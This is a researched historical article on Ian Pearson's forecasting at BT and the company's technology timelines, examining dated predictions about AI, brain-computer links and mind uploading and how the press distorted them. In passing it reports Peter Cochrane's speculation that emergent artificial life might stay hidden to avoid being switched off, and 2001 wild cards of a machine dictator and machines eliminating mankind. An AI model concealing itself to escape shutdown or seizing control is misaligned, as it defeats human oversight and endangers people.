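# Ian Pearson's forecasting work at BT and the BT technology timelines

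## Pearson's job at BT and the technology calendars of the 1990s

The BT technology timeline was a list of expected inventions and social changes, each with a year or range of years. Staff of British Telecommunications (BT), the United Kingdom's former state telephone monopoly, first made the list in 1991 and revised it every two or three years. In the 1990s it was usually called the technology calendar. Many entries concerned telephone switches and optical fibre, but others gave dates for artificial organs, household robots, computers more intelligent than people and a direct link between computer and brain.

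Ian Pearson, BT's futurologist from 1991 to 2007, is the forecaster most closely associated with the lists. He worked at BT Laboratories, the company's research site at Martlesham, Suffolk. He compiled the lists with Peter Cochrane, the head of research there, and later with Ian Neild.

Pearson came to forecasting from engineering. He graduated from Queen's University Belfast in 1981 in applied mathematics and theoretical physics, according to *Ian Pearson*, a biography from his speaking agency, Speakers Den. He then spent four years at Shorts Missile Systems, on work ranging from mechanical engineering to simulating battlefield strategy, according to Travolution's *Profile*. In 1985 he joined BT Laboratories as a performance analyst, and he later worked on network design, cybernetics and mobile systems. By 1991 he was planning networks for the far future and found that he could write about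 the future all day without a manager sending him back to engineering. Journalists began to call him a futurologist in about 1993, a title he preferred to "executive engineer".

Cochrane was senior to Pearson and had his own public profile. Grossman reports in *His PC should be proud of him* that Cochrane left school at 15, started at BT digging holes for cables, and eventually earned a doctorate after night school and university. According to the note on him in Cochrane (1998), *A Glimpse of the Future (a web of unnatural laws)*, he had been head of research since 1993. He put the laboratory's staff at 6,000 development engineers and 660 researchers. From April 1996 he also wrote a weekly column in the Daily Telegraph. Newspapers often reported "BT's predictions" without much care over which of the two men had made them, though the two did not always agree.

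### Why a telephone company wanted dates

Telephone networks take decades to build and pay for. Grossman mentions a £28 billion programme to renew Britain's telecommunications that began in 1974 and was winding down in the 1990s, as BT started to consider the next one. A company planning such a programme has to guess which switches and cables will become obsolete before they earn back their cost, and a forecast that gives a year is more useful for this than a general sense of where technology is heading.

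The organisation had a history of this kind of forecasting. Ward's *Computing the Long Range* traces the telephone system's Long Range Planning Department from 1966 to 1981, when it used computer simulations to generate business plans and helped turn a public monopoly into a competitive private industry. Pearson had spent a decade in computer modelling and began his futures work with the same tools. He soon found them of limited use because a forecaster never knows all the variables or equations, so the calendars relied on reading and judgement.

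Pearson defended the job by comparing business to driving a car in fog. The driver cannot see clearly and may misread a shape in the distance, but still looks out of the window. He told Travolution that anyone of reasonable intelligence could do the work, and that he hoped to have retired before anyone proved him wrong.

The forecasts were also useful for selling. *British Researchers Plan Future Electronic Society*, an article in Signal, the magazine of the American military communications and electronics association AFCEA, describes BT around 2000 as wanting customers to see it as a technology partner and no longer as a supplier of telephone lines. BT regularly invited customers into the laboratory. In one exercise, three senior people from a client company had to imagine that it had just dismissed them, then work with three BT experts to design a rival that would put it out of business.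 A dated list of coming technologies would be useful in such a session even if some of the dates were wrong.

### How a list was made

Paul McIlroy produced the first timeline in 1991, according to the preface to the November 2001 edition. For later editions, the editors started from the previous one, removed developments that had already happened, changed some of the dates, and added new items from journals, the web, conversations with experts and their own thinking. The method hardly changed afterwards. *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild, 2005) lists as its sources the preceding timeline, the web, magazines, "chats with world experts" and newsletters, including Cochrane's.

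When an item appears in three successive editions, the repetition adds little support for it and shows mainly that nobody had found a reason to delete it. The editors carried entries forward by default, and one of the outside newsletters they consulted came from a man who had compiled earlier editions.

In an interview with the site ITWales, partly reproduced in Nova (2006), *Interview of BT Futurologist Ian Pearson*, Pearson described how he and his colleagues came up with new entries. When they learned that somebody had begun research in some field, they considered it alongside other research they knew of and asked what products companies could make from the combination in a decade or so. Then they tried to guess what people would do with those products, which meant "sitting around and talking about it an awful lot", and used common sense and business intuition to discard whatever people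 would not want. Pearson said he had stopped keeping up with his reading in about 1993 or 1994 and had since only hoped not to fall too far behind.

Each published entry is a single line giving a development and a date, with no probability, no definition of what would count as success, and no explanation of how the date was derived. The date may be the year by which the compilers thought the event as likely as not, the single most likely year, or the earliest year the technology would allow. A forecast that comes true five years late is a fair result on one of these readings and a failure on another. Some entries are so vague that almost anything would satisfy them. For example, an undated item in Tech Monitor, a trade news site, lists a Martlesham prediction that by 2020 scientists will have discovered means of communication beyond those now available.

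### "200 futures for 2020"

The best-documented list of the decade is an article by Pearson and Cochrane, "200 futures for 2020", in the January 1995 issue of British Telecommunications Engineering. The journal belonged to the Institution of British Telecommunications Engineers, so the first readers were colleagues in the trade. In *Publications*, the full list of his papers, Cochrane puts Pearson's name first, gives the length as seven pages and records that the institution awarded the article a "highly commended" prize. At nearly thirty futures a page, the article had little room to give reasons for them.

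Cerillion's *Back to the Future* (2025), a post by a telecoms software company, reprints a selection of the forecasts. Some were about networks: broadband ISDN, a faster successor to the digital telephone line, would be in widespread use by 1998, and speech of ordinary telephone quality would be compressed to 2 to 4 kilobits per second by 2008. Virtual reality would reach the living area in 1999, and computers would pass 10 teraflops (ten trillion arithmetical operations a second) in 2004. In 2005 people at home would look up information using ordinary sentences, and many people in different places would share one virtual space. Speech dialling would come in 2011 and three-dimensional video conferencing in 2023. The selection also includes a general picture of 2020, in which electronic shopping would be the norm, electronic cash would have replaced most notes and coins, "electronic addiction"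 would be a serious problem, and there would be deep underground cities and regular crewed flights to Mars.

The technology calendar that Pearson and Cochrane compiled in the same period ran to 2025 and drew on a worldwide survey of scientific journals. They predicted that tactile sensors would match human touch in 2015, and that by 2025 laboratories would be developing artificial eyes, ears, legs, lungs and kidneys, a way to store living people by hibernation, and an artificial brain of 10,000 cells. The last prediction was a direct link between computer and brain, also in development by 2025.

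Readers can easily miss the scale of these entries and the stage each one describes. A human brain has something like 86 billion neurons, so an artificial brain of 10,000 cells is a modest laboratory project, and we can infer little from it about a machine that thinks like a person. Newspapers tended to leave out the stage. Broadband ISDN is "in widespread use" on its date, while the brain link is only "in development", and a technology can stay in development for decades before anyone can buy it, or never go on sale.

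Most of the computing entries assumed that the average desktop computer would be a million times more powerful in 25 years. The calendar did not include the calculation behind this figure, which requires about 20 doublings, or one every 15 months. Doubling every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law (the observation that the number of components on a chip grows exponentially), gives a factor of about 100,000 over the same period, and doubling every two years gives less than 6,000.

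### Pearson in the Independent, and Gann's objection

In 1995, the Independent's *Do technophobes have a future?* presented the calendar to general readers. The article opens with the newspaper's own picture of 2025, in which a suburban house has a robot lawnmower and doors that recognise the family's faces, while an "information underclass" is excluded from such technology. Pearson insisted that the technical forecasts were realistic because they built on what engineers already knew to be feasible. According to the article, the calendar's credibility depended on chips continuing to gain speed and memory.

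He made two further points there, mainly about society. He thought the watershed would come when computers could design other computers. After that, they might start to replace skilled people whose work had seemed safe, and he admitted that nobody really knew what people would do "in 30 years' time, when computers can do their jobs better". He also feared that society would split between employed people who could handle information and an unemployable class who could not. He hoped this would not happen but called it "a distinct possibility".

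David Gann, a technology analyst at the Science Policy Research Unit of Sussex University, raised a useful objection to the calendars. He told the newspaper that many inventions work but find no buyers, because people don't need them, or they cost too much, or they are too awkward to use. His example was room lighting run from a programmable controller, which never caught on because "it was easier to turn a switch on". He had just come back from Japan, where engineers had designed a toilet that analysed urine while other devices took the user's pulse and blood pressure. The results would be sent to the local hospital. He saw the sense in this, since it might save needless visits by doctors and ambulances, but he wondered whether anyone could trust such machines to work when it mattered.

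Gann's objection applies only to the entries about use, which require a forecast of taste and price as well as engineering. An entry that promises only the development of an artificial kidney can come true even if nobody buys one. Pearson accepted the principle behind the objection. In the ITWales interview he gave his own example of a flop, a home so thoroughly networked that its owner could close the curtains from the office, which is similar to Gann's light controller. The two men disagreed about whether engineers talking among themselves can tell the flops from the successes in advance. The lists suggest that they could do so only roughly, since the entries included virtual reality in the living area by 1999 and, in a later list, a talking email pager with a magnet for attaching it to the refrigerator.

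### Chips in the head

On 28 May 1995 the Independent's Sunday edition published the story that fixed the public idea of BT's forecasts. *The ultimate PC* (Connor, 1995) reported that the human brain might be connected directly to computers within 50 years. Scientists would begin to develop the link by 2020, possibly by growing nerve cells on a silicon chip, and people who had it could then carry the whole Encyclopaedia Britannica in their heads. Connor attributes all of this to Cochrane and does not mention Pearson, though the study he describes has much in common with the calendar. The accompanying list includes daily health checks by telephone in 2000, artificial noses with the full human range in 2008, and, in 2011, self-propelled medical devices that travel through blood vessels.

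It also lists a telephone that dials when its owner speaks to it, dated 2006. "200 futures for 2020" had put speech dialling in 2011. The two dates need not conflict, because the article specified recognition "in switch equipment", meaning in the exchange, while in Connor's item the phone itself recognises the voice. But a reader who saw only the words "speech dialling" could not have known that the five-year difference depended on the recogniser's location.

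The argument behind the brain story's dates is weak. Cochrane told Connor that in 2015 a computer would equal a person "in terms of storing the stuff you and I can store". That is a claim about memory, which one can at least try to forecast by extrapolating a trend. A few paragraphs later, the claim has become that supercomputers will "match human brain power" in 2015 and desktop computers will do so five years later, and that these machines will talk and listen with apparent feeling. Nothing in between explains how a machine with enough storage would come to think.

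Pearson took the same step two years later. MikeRose (1997) passed on an e-zine's digest of a Daily Telegraph report of 26 April 1997 in *Future Tech*, a message to the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed using technology to extend and enhance human life. The digest quotes Pearson as saying that computers would be more intelligent and creative than humans in 2015 "because of advances in processing speed and memory storage". By 2025, it would be possible to read what a brain was thinking and to feed information into it instead of learning. Artificial cats and dogs would arrive in 2010. He already had a prototype cat in his kitchen, and with legs, fur and a radio link to a powerful computer, it could book taxis, do the shopping and keep the accounts. Artificial lungs, kidneys and livers would follow in 2030. An artificial brain would arrive in 2037, no bigger than the natural one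 but more powerful, and suitable for transplant because it could control a body.

These words reached the list at third hand, and the digest has at least one doubtful detail, its description of Pearson as head of his department. It also mentions an earlier BT prediction, of chips in the head whose contents someone could download at death, but doesn't say who made it. Cochrane had published a column called "Capturing the Soul of Man" the year before, so the idea was certainly circulating at Martlesham, but nothing in the digest supports crediting it to Pearson. The man who forwarded the digest expressed doubt only about the last entry, an artificial brain by 2037, which he did not believe. He asked, "Have British Telecom gone absolutely mad?"

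The dates of the later entries are a better reason for doubt than the strangeness of the entry. If computers surpass people in intelligence and creativity in 2015, they should be able to design better computers, which Pearson had called the watershed. Later advances should then come quickly or become impossible to date. Instead, the list moves at an even pace to organs in 2030 and a brain in 2037, as if human engineers were still doing the work at human speed. The compilers dated each entry separately, and their method had no step for adjusting one entry in light of another.

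### The calendar at the end of the decade

By the time of the Signal article, the calendar extended to 2040, the date it gave for nuclear fusion power and a moon base the size of a small village. Cochrane was the spokesman, and the article does not mention Pearson. The calendar forecast computers that write their own software within the next five years. For 2010 it forecast intelligent housework robots and "expert systems" (programs that reason from stored specialist knowledge) that would be better than humans at learning and logic. By 2025, it forecast, developed countries might have more robots than people. Comparing this calendar with the earlier lists shows which dates the editors had moved.

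| Development | Mid-1990s lists | April 1997, from MikeRose | About 2000, from AFCEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest computers | 10 teraflops in 2004 | none given | 1 petaflops (1,000 teraflops) by about 2005 |
| Artificial brain of 10,000 cells | in development by 2025 | none given | by 2010 |
| Machines ahead of people | none given | more intelligent and creative, 2015 | better at learning and logic, 2010; greater knowledge, 2020 |
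| Link between brain and computer | in development by 2025 | thoughts read and information fed in, 2025 | thought as everyday input, 2025; full link, 2030 |
| Complete artificial brain | none given | 2037 | 2035 |

The nearer entries had changed considerably, while the farthest had hardly changed. The supercomputer expected in the middle of the next decade was now forecast to be a hundred times faster, and the brain of 10,000 cells was expected 15 years earlier. Cochrane explained that some forecasts from five years before had already come true and others were about to, well ahead of time. "This says that the technology is speeding up," he told the magazine. It may have been, but early arrivals alone cannot establish that. The entries running late would also have to be counted, and the article mentions none.

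Cochrane's own account of machine intelligence is also hard to reconcile with any forecast extrapolated from hardware trends. He said that a laptop of the day had far more processing power than an ant, but that the ant was smarter. (He gave the ant 200 neurons, which is too few by a factor of roughly a thousand.) The laptop lacked the ant's rich sensory information, and Cochrane expected "some very magic stuff" once machines had senses, massive interconnection and a measure of uncertainty. He predicted that artificial life would at some point "spontaneously erupt out of the silicon world" without anyone having built it, and that people might not be clever enough to recognise it. He thought it might even keep quiet to avoid being switched off.

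Pearson's watershed of 1995, computers that design computers, was a different sort of event. Engineers could work towards it and would notice when they had achieved it, whereas a forecaster has no way to date an eruption that nobody plans and perhaps nobody detects. Cochrane placed the eruption only "in the long term".

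## The 2001 timeline and how newspapers reported it

Pearson published his own picture of 2020 at about the time of the Signal article, in *Technology Timeline* (Pearson, 2000), a thirteen-page paper for the BT Technology Journal. He conceded that any detailed picture of 2020 had to be guesswork, which he called "always fun". He took the rates at which many technologies were developing, estimated what would become possible and when, and then considered how the technologies would affect one another and society. He thought this would help people plan, even though many things would turn out differently.

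He expected the greatest changes in computing. By 2020 people would share the planet with synthetic intelligent life forms, which might even have legal rights. These would already have caught up with human intelligence "in overall terms", although there would still be a few things only people could do. They would develop most new knowledge, and people would have to accept the benefits without understanding all of it. Characters from computer games would evolve into entertainers and even chat show hosts. Some of a person's friends might be synthetic, and the person would not necessarily know which, because many friendships would exist only over the internet.

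The phrase "in overall terms" makes the central claim hard to test. Computers in 2000 beat people at arithmetic and chess but were very poor at following a conversation or recognising the objects on a table. Whether a machine with such uneven abilities has caught up overall depends on how much weight each ability gets, and a forecaster who does not fix the weights can declare a match at almost any date.

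The claim soon reached American readers. According to *High-Tech Life-Forms Are on the Way*, a short magazine item, Pearson told the World Future Society, a forecasting organisation in Bethesda, Maryland, that synthetic life forms would catch up with human intelligence before 2020. The item also mentions insect-like robots for warfare and electronic wallpaper that reduces background noise. In *Warning*, a newspaper column of 29 December, McFeatters (2000) mocked the society's forecasts and told readers that "you might be sued by your virtual cat". He did not name Pearson, but his line about synthetic life forms in 2020 is so close to the paper that it very probably derives from it, although Pearson had written that they "may even have legal rights" and the column said they "will have" them.

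### The care economy

In 1995 Pearson said nobody really knew what people would do once computers could do their jobs better. By 2000 he had an answer, which he called the care economy. He predicted that machines would gradually take over both physical and mental work, and people would concentrate on the human side of whatever they did. He expected people to keep using machines, which could amplify even a little creativity, making work more productive and play more enjoyable.

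Travolution later reported a forecast that by 2015 people would have the hands-on jobs that require contact, such as teaching children, hairdressing and physiotherapy. People who did desk jobs using their brains would be redundant because machines would do the same work for free. Pearson gave a different account in The Register's *Men to lose battle with robots* (2006), where he expected machines to take over many traditionally male jobs that require intellect, including programming, within 10 or 20 years. He expected women's "softer skills" to remain in demand and named public relations, marketing, human resources and nursing as relatively safe.

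These two lists of safe jobs are not very consistent. Hairdressers and physiotherapists are safe in the Travolution version because they touch their clients. The Register's version includes people in marketing and public relations, who mostly sit at desks and write, and whose jobs are safe only if machines remain poor at dealing with people. Pearson's own forecasts make that doubtful, since he expected synthetic friends that people could not tell from human ones.

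The forecast of a care economy depends on assuming either that machines will be unable to do caring work or that people will want a human being to do it even when a machine could do it as well. Under the first assumption, the care economy lasts only until engineers build a machine that can do the work. The second would support a lasting care economy, but it is a forecast about taste, of the kind that Gann had warned engineers about. Pearson's prediction of synthetic chat show hosts suggests that he did not hold this second assumption consistently.

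### The entries of November 2001

The fifth edition of the timeline was white paper WP106, by Pearson and Neild. It is dated 21 November 2001 and carries the name of BTexact Technologies, as BT then called its research arm. Pearson and Neild compiled its roughly 500 entries largely by revising the previous edition. The entries on AI, computer speed and human enhancement give the following sequence.

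| Year | Artificial intelligence | Computer speed | Human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Chatbots that 95% of people cannot tell from a person | | |
| 2010 | AI entity passes a GCSE | Supercomputer as fast as the brain; exaFLOPS machine | |
| 2011 | AI entity passes an A level; machines write most software | | |
| 2013 | AI entity gains a degree | | |
| 2015 | | Desktop computer as fast as the brain | |
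| 2016 | AI entity gains a PhD | | |
| 2017 | Machine knowledge exceeds human knowledge | | |
| 2018 | AI entity wins a Nobel Prize | | |
| 2020 | Electronic life form has basic rights | | Memory enhancement |
| 2025 | | | Brain implants |
| 2030 | Robots physically and mentally superior to people | | Full direct brain link |
| 2033 | | | Brain "add-ons" |
| 2035 | | | Artificial brain |

GCSEs and A levels are school exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16 and 18. An exaFLOPS machine performs 10^18 arithmetic operations a second.

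The exam entries are an improvement on much of the 1990s material, because an exam has a syllabus, a mark scheme and an examiner with no stake in the forecast. But Pearson and Neild did not define an "AI entity", and GCSEs are exams in separate subjects, so a program that could solve equations might pass mathematics long before any program could write about a poem. The chatbot entry also needs conditions, such as a time limit. Alan Turing specified five minutes of questioning when he made a similar forecast in 1950, and a machine that passes for a person over five minutes may fail over an hour.

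The intervals between the AI entity's qualifications resemble an English student's, but are mostly shorter. A student typically takes two years to go from GCSE to A level, three more to earn a degree and another three or four to earn a doctorate, while the AI entity takes one, two and three years for the same stages. Nothing about computers requires this order or spacing. People find degree work harder than school work partly because it builds on what they learned at school, but a program can do some advanced tasks well and fail at things a child can do. By the timeline's dates, machines would be writing most of the world's software in 2011, two years before one could earn a degree.

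The Nobel Prize entry depends on the prize committees as well as on a machine's ability. Committees often wait decades to reward a discovery, and they choose people or, for the peace prize, sometimes organisations. To win in 2018, two years after the first machine doctorate, a machine would have to make a great discovery almost at once, and the committee would have to change its habits. The entry on basic rights similarly needs a parliament or a court to act. Both entries are forecasts about institutions, but the list's compilers worked mainly from what engineers were developing.

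Pearson and Neild were more optimistic about computer speed than BT's forecasters had been in the 1990s. Cochrane had expected supercomputers to match the brain in 2015 and desktop machines to do so in 2020. The 2001 edition moved these dates to 2010 and 2015. The calendar that AFCEA described had a petaflops machine arriving by about 2005, so an exaFLOPS machine in 2010 would mean a thousandfold increase in five years, or a doubling every six months. The mid-1990s calendar was based on a doubling about every 15 months for desktop computers.

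The five-year interval is also too short. In 2001 the fastest supercomputer was several thousand times faster than an ordinary desktop. At one doubling every 15 months, desktops would take about 15 years to reach that speed.

The enhancement dates, by contrast, had hardly changed. AFCEA's account of the earlier calendar gives the same years for brain implants (2025), a full brain link (2030) and an artificial brain (2035). The last of these comes 17 years after a machine wins a Nobel Prize and five years after robots become mentally superior to people, so it cannot mean the first machine that thinks as well as a person. It probably means a replacement organ, like the artificial hearts and kidneys elsewhere on the list, and the 1997 newspaper digest had described it that way.

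In *Re: New Scientist Note*, a message to an internet mailing list, Finney (2002) quoted Pearson as saying that computers would catch up with human intelligence overall by 2015 and would by then be designing their successors. Each generation would arrive sooner than human designers could have produced it, and would design a still better one. Pearson predicted that by 2048 computers would be approaching the limits set by physics, which he put at at least 1,000 million times the capability of the human brain in a single device.

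This is the feedback that was missing from the lists of the 1990s. Pearson thought its impact would be hard to overstate, but his figures imply a surprisingly small effect. A factor of 1,000 million is about 30 doublings, or one every 13 months between 2015 and 2048. Under the assumption behind the earlier calendars, human engineers were already achieving one every 15 months. Either the passage greatly understates what self-improving machines would do, or Pearson expected them to be only slightly better at computer design than human engineers. The timeline's entries after 2018 also imply slow progress, with 12 years between the Nobel Prize and the superior robots. One possible reason is that the robots had to be superior physically as well as mentally, and that Pearson and Neild expected the bodies to take longer.

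### Wild cards and the warning in the preface

Pearson and Neild put their most alarming items in an appendix of wild cards, adapted from the work of the American futurist John Petersen. Futurists had used the term for about ten years to describe improbable events that would have a large effect. In *Wild Cards* (2001), an article based on his book *Out of the Blue*, Petersen added four conditions: a wild card is global in scope and directly affects the human condition; it may be disruptive, for better or worse; no single institution, group or individual can control it; and it moves rapidly.

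The BT appendix gave the earliest year in which each wild card could happen: 2015 for self-aware machine intelligence, 2020 for a global machine dictator, and 2030 for the elimination of mankind by smart machines. Pearson and Neild therefore thought machines could not wipe out mankind before 2030, but they did not necessarily expect it to happen that year, or at all. Because the appendix printed years beside events much as the main list did, a reader who missed the explanation would take 2030 for a prediction.

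The appendix also seems to conflict with the main list. It treats self-aware machine intelligence as a wild card, which is by definition improbable, but the main list has an electronic life form receiving basic rights in 2020, which Pearson and Neild apparently did expect. The entry does not specify whether the life form would be self-aware. The law already gives rights to companies, which are not self-aware, but doing the same for a machine would be a much less dramatic event than the phrase "electronic life form" suggests.

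In the preface they warned that the risk to mankind was rising exponentially, because remedies lag behind the dangers that technology creates. For example, if new dangers appear at a rate that doubles every ten years and each remedy arrives five years after its danger, the dangers without a remedy are always those from the past five years. Their number also doubles every ten years. The risk can therefore grow exponentially even if the delay stays constant and engineers eventually solve every problem.

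The conclusion depends on the delay staying roughly constant. If better technology also shortens the search for remedies as fast as the dangers multiply, the number of unsolved dangers stops growing. The kind of danger matters too, since a thousand new computer viruses without a remedy may threaten mankind less than one engineered disease. The preface is a reasonable argument for working on remedies early, but it cannot support an estimate of how large the risk was in 2001 or would be in 2030.

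### The reports of January 2002

Newspapers reported the timeline about two months after its date. David Derbyshire, the Daily Telegraph's science correspondent, covered it in *Robot stars 'will be the top earners by 2010'*, published on 18 January 2002. That date is part of the web address given in *ROBOT* (Molloy, 2002), a message that passed the story on to a mailing list the same day. Molloy kept the paragraphs on celebrities and the dates for AI, and cut almost everything else.

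Derbyshire began with the show business predictions that by 2010 the world's highest-earning actor, pop star or model would be a synthetic "celeb-bot" and a quarter of the faces on television would be artificial. He then turned to what he called disturbing news for humanity, starting with a machine passing a GCSE. Later in the article he listed Barbie dolls with a social life on the internet, designer babies by 2005, online voting in 2007 and, in 2012, the orgasmatron, a device from Woody Allen's film *Sleeper*.

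Most of Derbyshire's AI dates match the white paper, including those for the degree, the Nobel Prize, basic rights and the superior robots, but three are earlier: 2006 instead of 2010 for the GCSE, 2007 instead of 2011 for the A level, and 2015 instead of 2016 for the PhD. Both school exams are exactly four years early, which makes a simple misprint unlikely. He may have worked from a draft or a press summary with different dates. He told readers that a machine would pass a school exam in four years, while Pearson and Neild had allowed nine.

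He also described the 500 predictions as new, which made a revised list sound like the result of a fresh investigation. Most of them came from earlier editions, and some of the most striking, such as the artificial brain in 2035, had the same dates as before.

The most serious error concerns life expectancy. Derbyshire wrote that it "will approach 100 by 2020", but the white paper lists this as a wild card, with 2020 as the earliest possible year. Pearson and Neild were right to class it that way. Life expectancy in Britain was then about 78 and had been rising by two or three years a decade, so an increase of some twenty years in under two decades would have needed a medical revolution. Derbyshire also left out the machine dictator, the elimination of mankind and the warning in the preface, though he reported the item about GCSEs.

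The story quotes only Pearson. An outside engineer could have asked what an AI entity was, or why a machine would need three years to earn a doctorate. Pearson himself offered some caution, telling the newspaper that not every technology would succeed in the marketplace and that "some won't ever be implemented at all". He also said that he had probably made more errors with virtual reality than with anything else. These remarks come near the end, after about thirty predictions, nearly all of which Derbyshire introduced with "will".

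Jane Wakefield reported the timeline for BBC News on the same day. Her dates for the exams seem to have been closer to the document. *Predicting The Future* (2002), a sceptical comment on her article by the American technology site Techdirt, gives the forecast as robots passing school exams in "8 years or so", which fits 2010 and not the Telegraph's 2006. Wakefield also pointed out that most of the predictions concerned leisure goods, a useful point that Derbyshire left out.

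Techdirt complained that the predictions were easy to make, since Pearson had either borrowed them from science fiction or extrapolated a few years from something people were already discussing. The orgasmatron is a fair example of borrowing, but Techdirt overlooked the dates. In 2002 anyone could have predicted a thinking machine, but it was hard to say when it would arrive. Techdirt's stronger complaint was that the BBC had given no figures for how Pearson's older predictions had turned out. The Telegraph had at least printed a success rate, 85 per cent for short-range predictions from 1993, though it didn't explain who had calculated it. A reader of the Techdirt post remarked that in ten years it would be easy to search the web for what futurists had once said.

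In June 2002 Finney replied to a fragment in which Pearson appeared to say that he had a design for something 50,000 million times smarter than the human brain, with a target date of 2010. Finney suspected that a conversation had been transcribed wrongly, and thought Pearson might have meant an ultimate limit decades away. He then looked at the full timeline, which predicted artificial doctors by 2001, viruses aimed at toys by 2002 and robot talk show hosts by 2003. He judged that only about a third of the entries for 2002 and 2003 were coming true, mostly as demonstrations or small projects. He thought Pearson was a good storyteller but doubted his forecasting, and suspected that people wanted futurists to entertain them more than to inform them.

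## The 2005 timeline and the "download your mind" interview

On Sunday 22 May 2005 the Observer, a British newspaper, published an interview by David Smith in which Pearson forecast that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. Pearson called this downloading, though most writers now call it mind uploading. The news agency AFP reported the interview the same day, and TerraDaily carried the AFP story as *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005). Pearson thought uploading would be feasible for rich people by 2050, "so when you die it's not a major career problem". He thought poorer people would probably have to wait until 2075 or 2080, when it would be routine.

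He also thought that engineers could make a conscious computer with superhuman intelligence before 2020, though he acknowledged that others disagreed. For him, one of the main reasons to try was to give computers emotions. He wanted the computer on his aeroplane to be more terrified of crashing than he was, so that it would do everything it could to stay in the air. This is a weak reason, because an autopilot can put avoiding a crash above every other goal without feeling anything. Travolution lists machine consciousness among his projects at BT, so the subject was part of his job by then.

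### The argument from the PlayStation

Pearson's evidence was how fast computers were improving. Sony had presented the PlayStation 3 the week before, and he said it was 35 times as powerful as the previous model and had one per cent of the power of a human brain. CNN's report gives more of his argument, and *Brain Downloads "possibly by 2050"* (ReturnOfDOOK, 2005) is a copy of it that a forum user posted to a fan site for the musician Prince. In that copy, Pearson adds that the new console would have ranked as a supercomputer ten years earlier, and that a PlayStation 5 "will probably be as powerful as the human brain".

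This extrapolation is quite cautious. To get from one per cent of the brain's power to all of it in two generations, each console has to be only ten times as powerful as the last, and Sony had just claimed a 35-fold increase. At that pace, a PlayStation 4 would have about a third of the brain's power and a PlayStation 5 about twelve times the brain's power. Sony had been releasing a new PlayStation roughly every six years, so the fifth would go on sale in about 2018, shortly before Pearson's date for the conscious computer.

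The one per cent is harder to check, because neither AFP nor CNN gives a figure for the brain. Sony's factor of 35 matches the speeds it advertised for the main processors of the two consoles, about 6 gigaflops (billion arithmetical operations a second) for the old one and 218 for the new. If Pearson was using the 218-gigaflop figure, he put the brain at about 22 teraflops (trillion operations a second). CNN mentioned that IBM's BlueGene supercomputer could already perform 70.72 trillion calculations a second, which would make it three times as fast as a brain. Sony also advertised 2 teraflops for the whole new console, including the graphics chip, which would put the brain at 200 teraflops and BlueGene at about a third of the brain's speed.

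BlueGene did the calculations its programmers had written, and nobody suggested in 2005 that it had a third of a mind, or three minds. Neild gave a similar example in the preface to the August timeline, although he meant it to show how fast technology moves. He observed that the PlayStation 3 and Xbox 360 had the processing power of supercomputers from ten years earlier, and that people used them for entertainment.

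### What a fast computer lacks

To build an artificial mind, somebody has to write the program or find a way for the machine to learn it. Uploading a mind also requires recording the state of a person's brain in enough detail to reproduce that person. Faster processors make either kind of mind easier to run, but they do not provide the program or the recording.

Pearson's dates imply that computer speed was not the main obstacle to uploading a mind. The August timeline lists a supercomputer as fast as the brain by 2010 and a desktop computer as fast by 2017. A rich person could presumably rent a supercomputer, so if speed were the only obstacle, uploading should have been available about forty years before 2050. The reports of the interview contain no indication of what else would take those decades.

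*Future shock*, Pearson's undated comic essay about a bad day in 2020, offers part of an answer. It ends with an old age in which people link their brains to computers thousands of times faster. A person hit by a bus would then be "backed up on the network". So he seems to have imagined uploading through a live connection, which would at least explain why it had to wait for better links between brain and computer. He did not explain how the link would read out a mind.

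In the essay, Pearson calculated that a whole mind, stored at one atom per bit, would fit into a ten-thousandth of a pinhead. A pinhead contains something like 10^20 atoms, so he was allowing about 10^16 bits, or a little over 1,000 terabytes. An article from the Wellcome Collection reports a much lower estimate of his, 10 terabytes for all the information a brain processes in a lifetime. The article mentions it alongside BT's "Soul Catcher", a proposed chip that would record every thought and sensation a person had. The two estimates need not conflict, because a record would only have to contain what the person had experienced, while a copy of the person would also have to react to something new as that person would.

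The neuroscientist David Eagleman made a better case for uploading four years later. In *Silicon Immortality* (Eagleman, 2009), he argued that people would be able to copy the brain's structure digitally well before they understood how it worked. This deals with the missing program, since an exact enough copy would include it. The argument depends on the computational hypothesis, the idea that what matters about a brain is the computation it performs.

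The computing power needed also depends on how exact the copy has to be. Modelling the connections between neurons takes far less than modelling the chemistry inside every cell. Until somebody finds out which is enough, nobody can tell whether a PlayStation 3 has a hundredth or a millionth of the necessary power.

GE's *Could we upload a brain to a computer* raises the related objection that nobody designed the brain, so there is no reason to expect its operations to map simply onto digital logic. This does not rule out uploading, since a simulation could work without a simple mapping, but it does count against Pearson's percentage, which assumes a known rate for converting neural activity into operations per second. In *Brain downloads possible by 2050*, a discussion among Apple enthusiasts, one reader made a similar point about memory, which the brain stores in pieces and reassembles.

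According to Zimmer (2010), in *Can You Live Forever?*, the philosopher David Chalmers asked an audience whether even a perfectly simulated upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person. Chalmers saw no difference in principle between neurons and silicon, so he thought an upload could well be conscious. Pearson told the Observer that consciousness was "just another sense, effectively", but a computer can have sensors that monitor its own internal state and it would still be an open question whether it experiences anything.

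The question about identity matters more for Pearson's joke about death and careers. Chalmers pointed out that being the same person cannot require keeping the same atoms, because neurons constantly replace their molecules. But if a computer can run one copy of somebody, it can run two, and they cannot both be the original. Willett (2005), in *Copying consciousness*, a newspaper-style column prompted partly by the interview, asked what rights each version would have and predicted plenty of work for lawyers. Some advocates of uploading would replace the brain a small clump at a time, so that the person stays conscious throughout and only one version exists at the end. An article in Philosophy Now challenges a more basic assumption, that a person is the same thing as the information in a brain. If that is wrong, even a complete and accurate copy would not save anyone from dying.

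### How the story spread

Most of the later versions are based on AFP's report or CNN's, which left out different details. AFP reported that a games console had one per cent of a brain's power but omitted Pearson's prediction about the PlayStation 5. CNN included that prediction and his call for a "complete global debate" about building machines as smart as people, but omitted his admission that others disagreed about conscious computers. AFP also wrote that uploading might remain limited to the rich for "a decade or two more", although the dates it quoted are 25 or 30 years apart. De Maesschalck (2005), in *Virtual immortality possible by 2050?*, retold CNN's version for a computer hardware site and gave the correct interval.

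The Daily Star in Bangladesh published the AFP report within a day as *Death could be a thing of past by 2050* (2005). Twelve days later the newspaper printed a reader's reply, *Superman or supercomputer* (2005). The reader thought Pearson was predicting that supercomputers "will actually rule us" once people had programmed thought and emotion into them, but Pearson made no such prediction in the AFP story.

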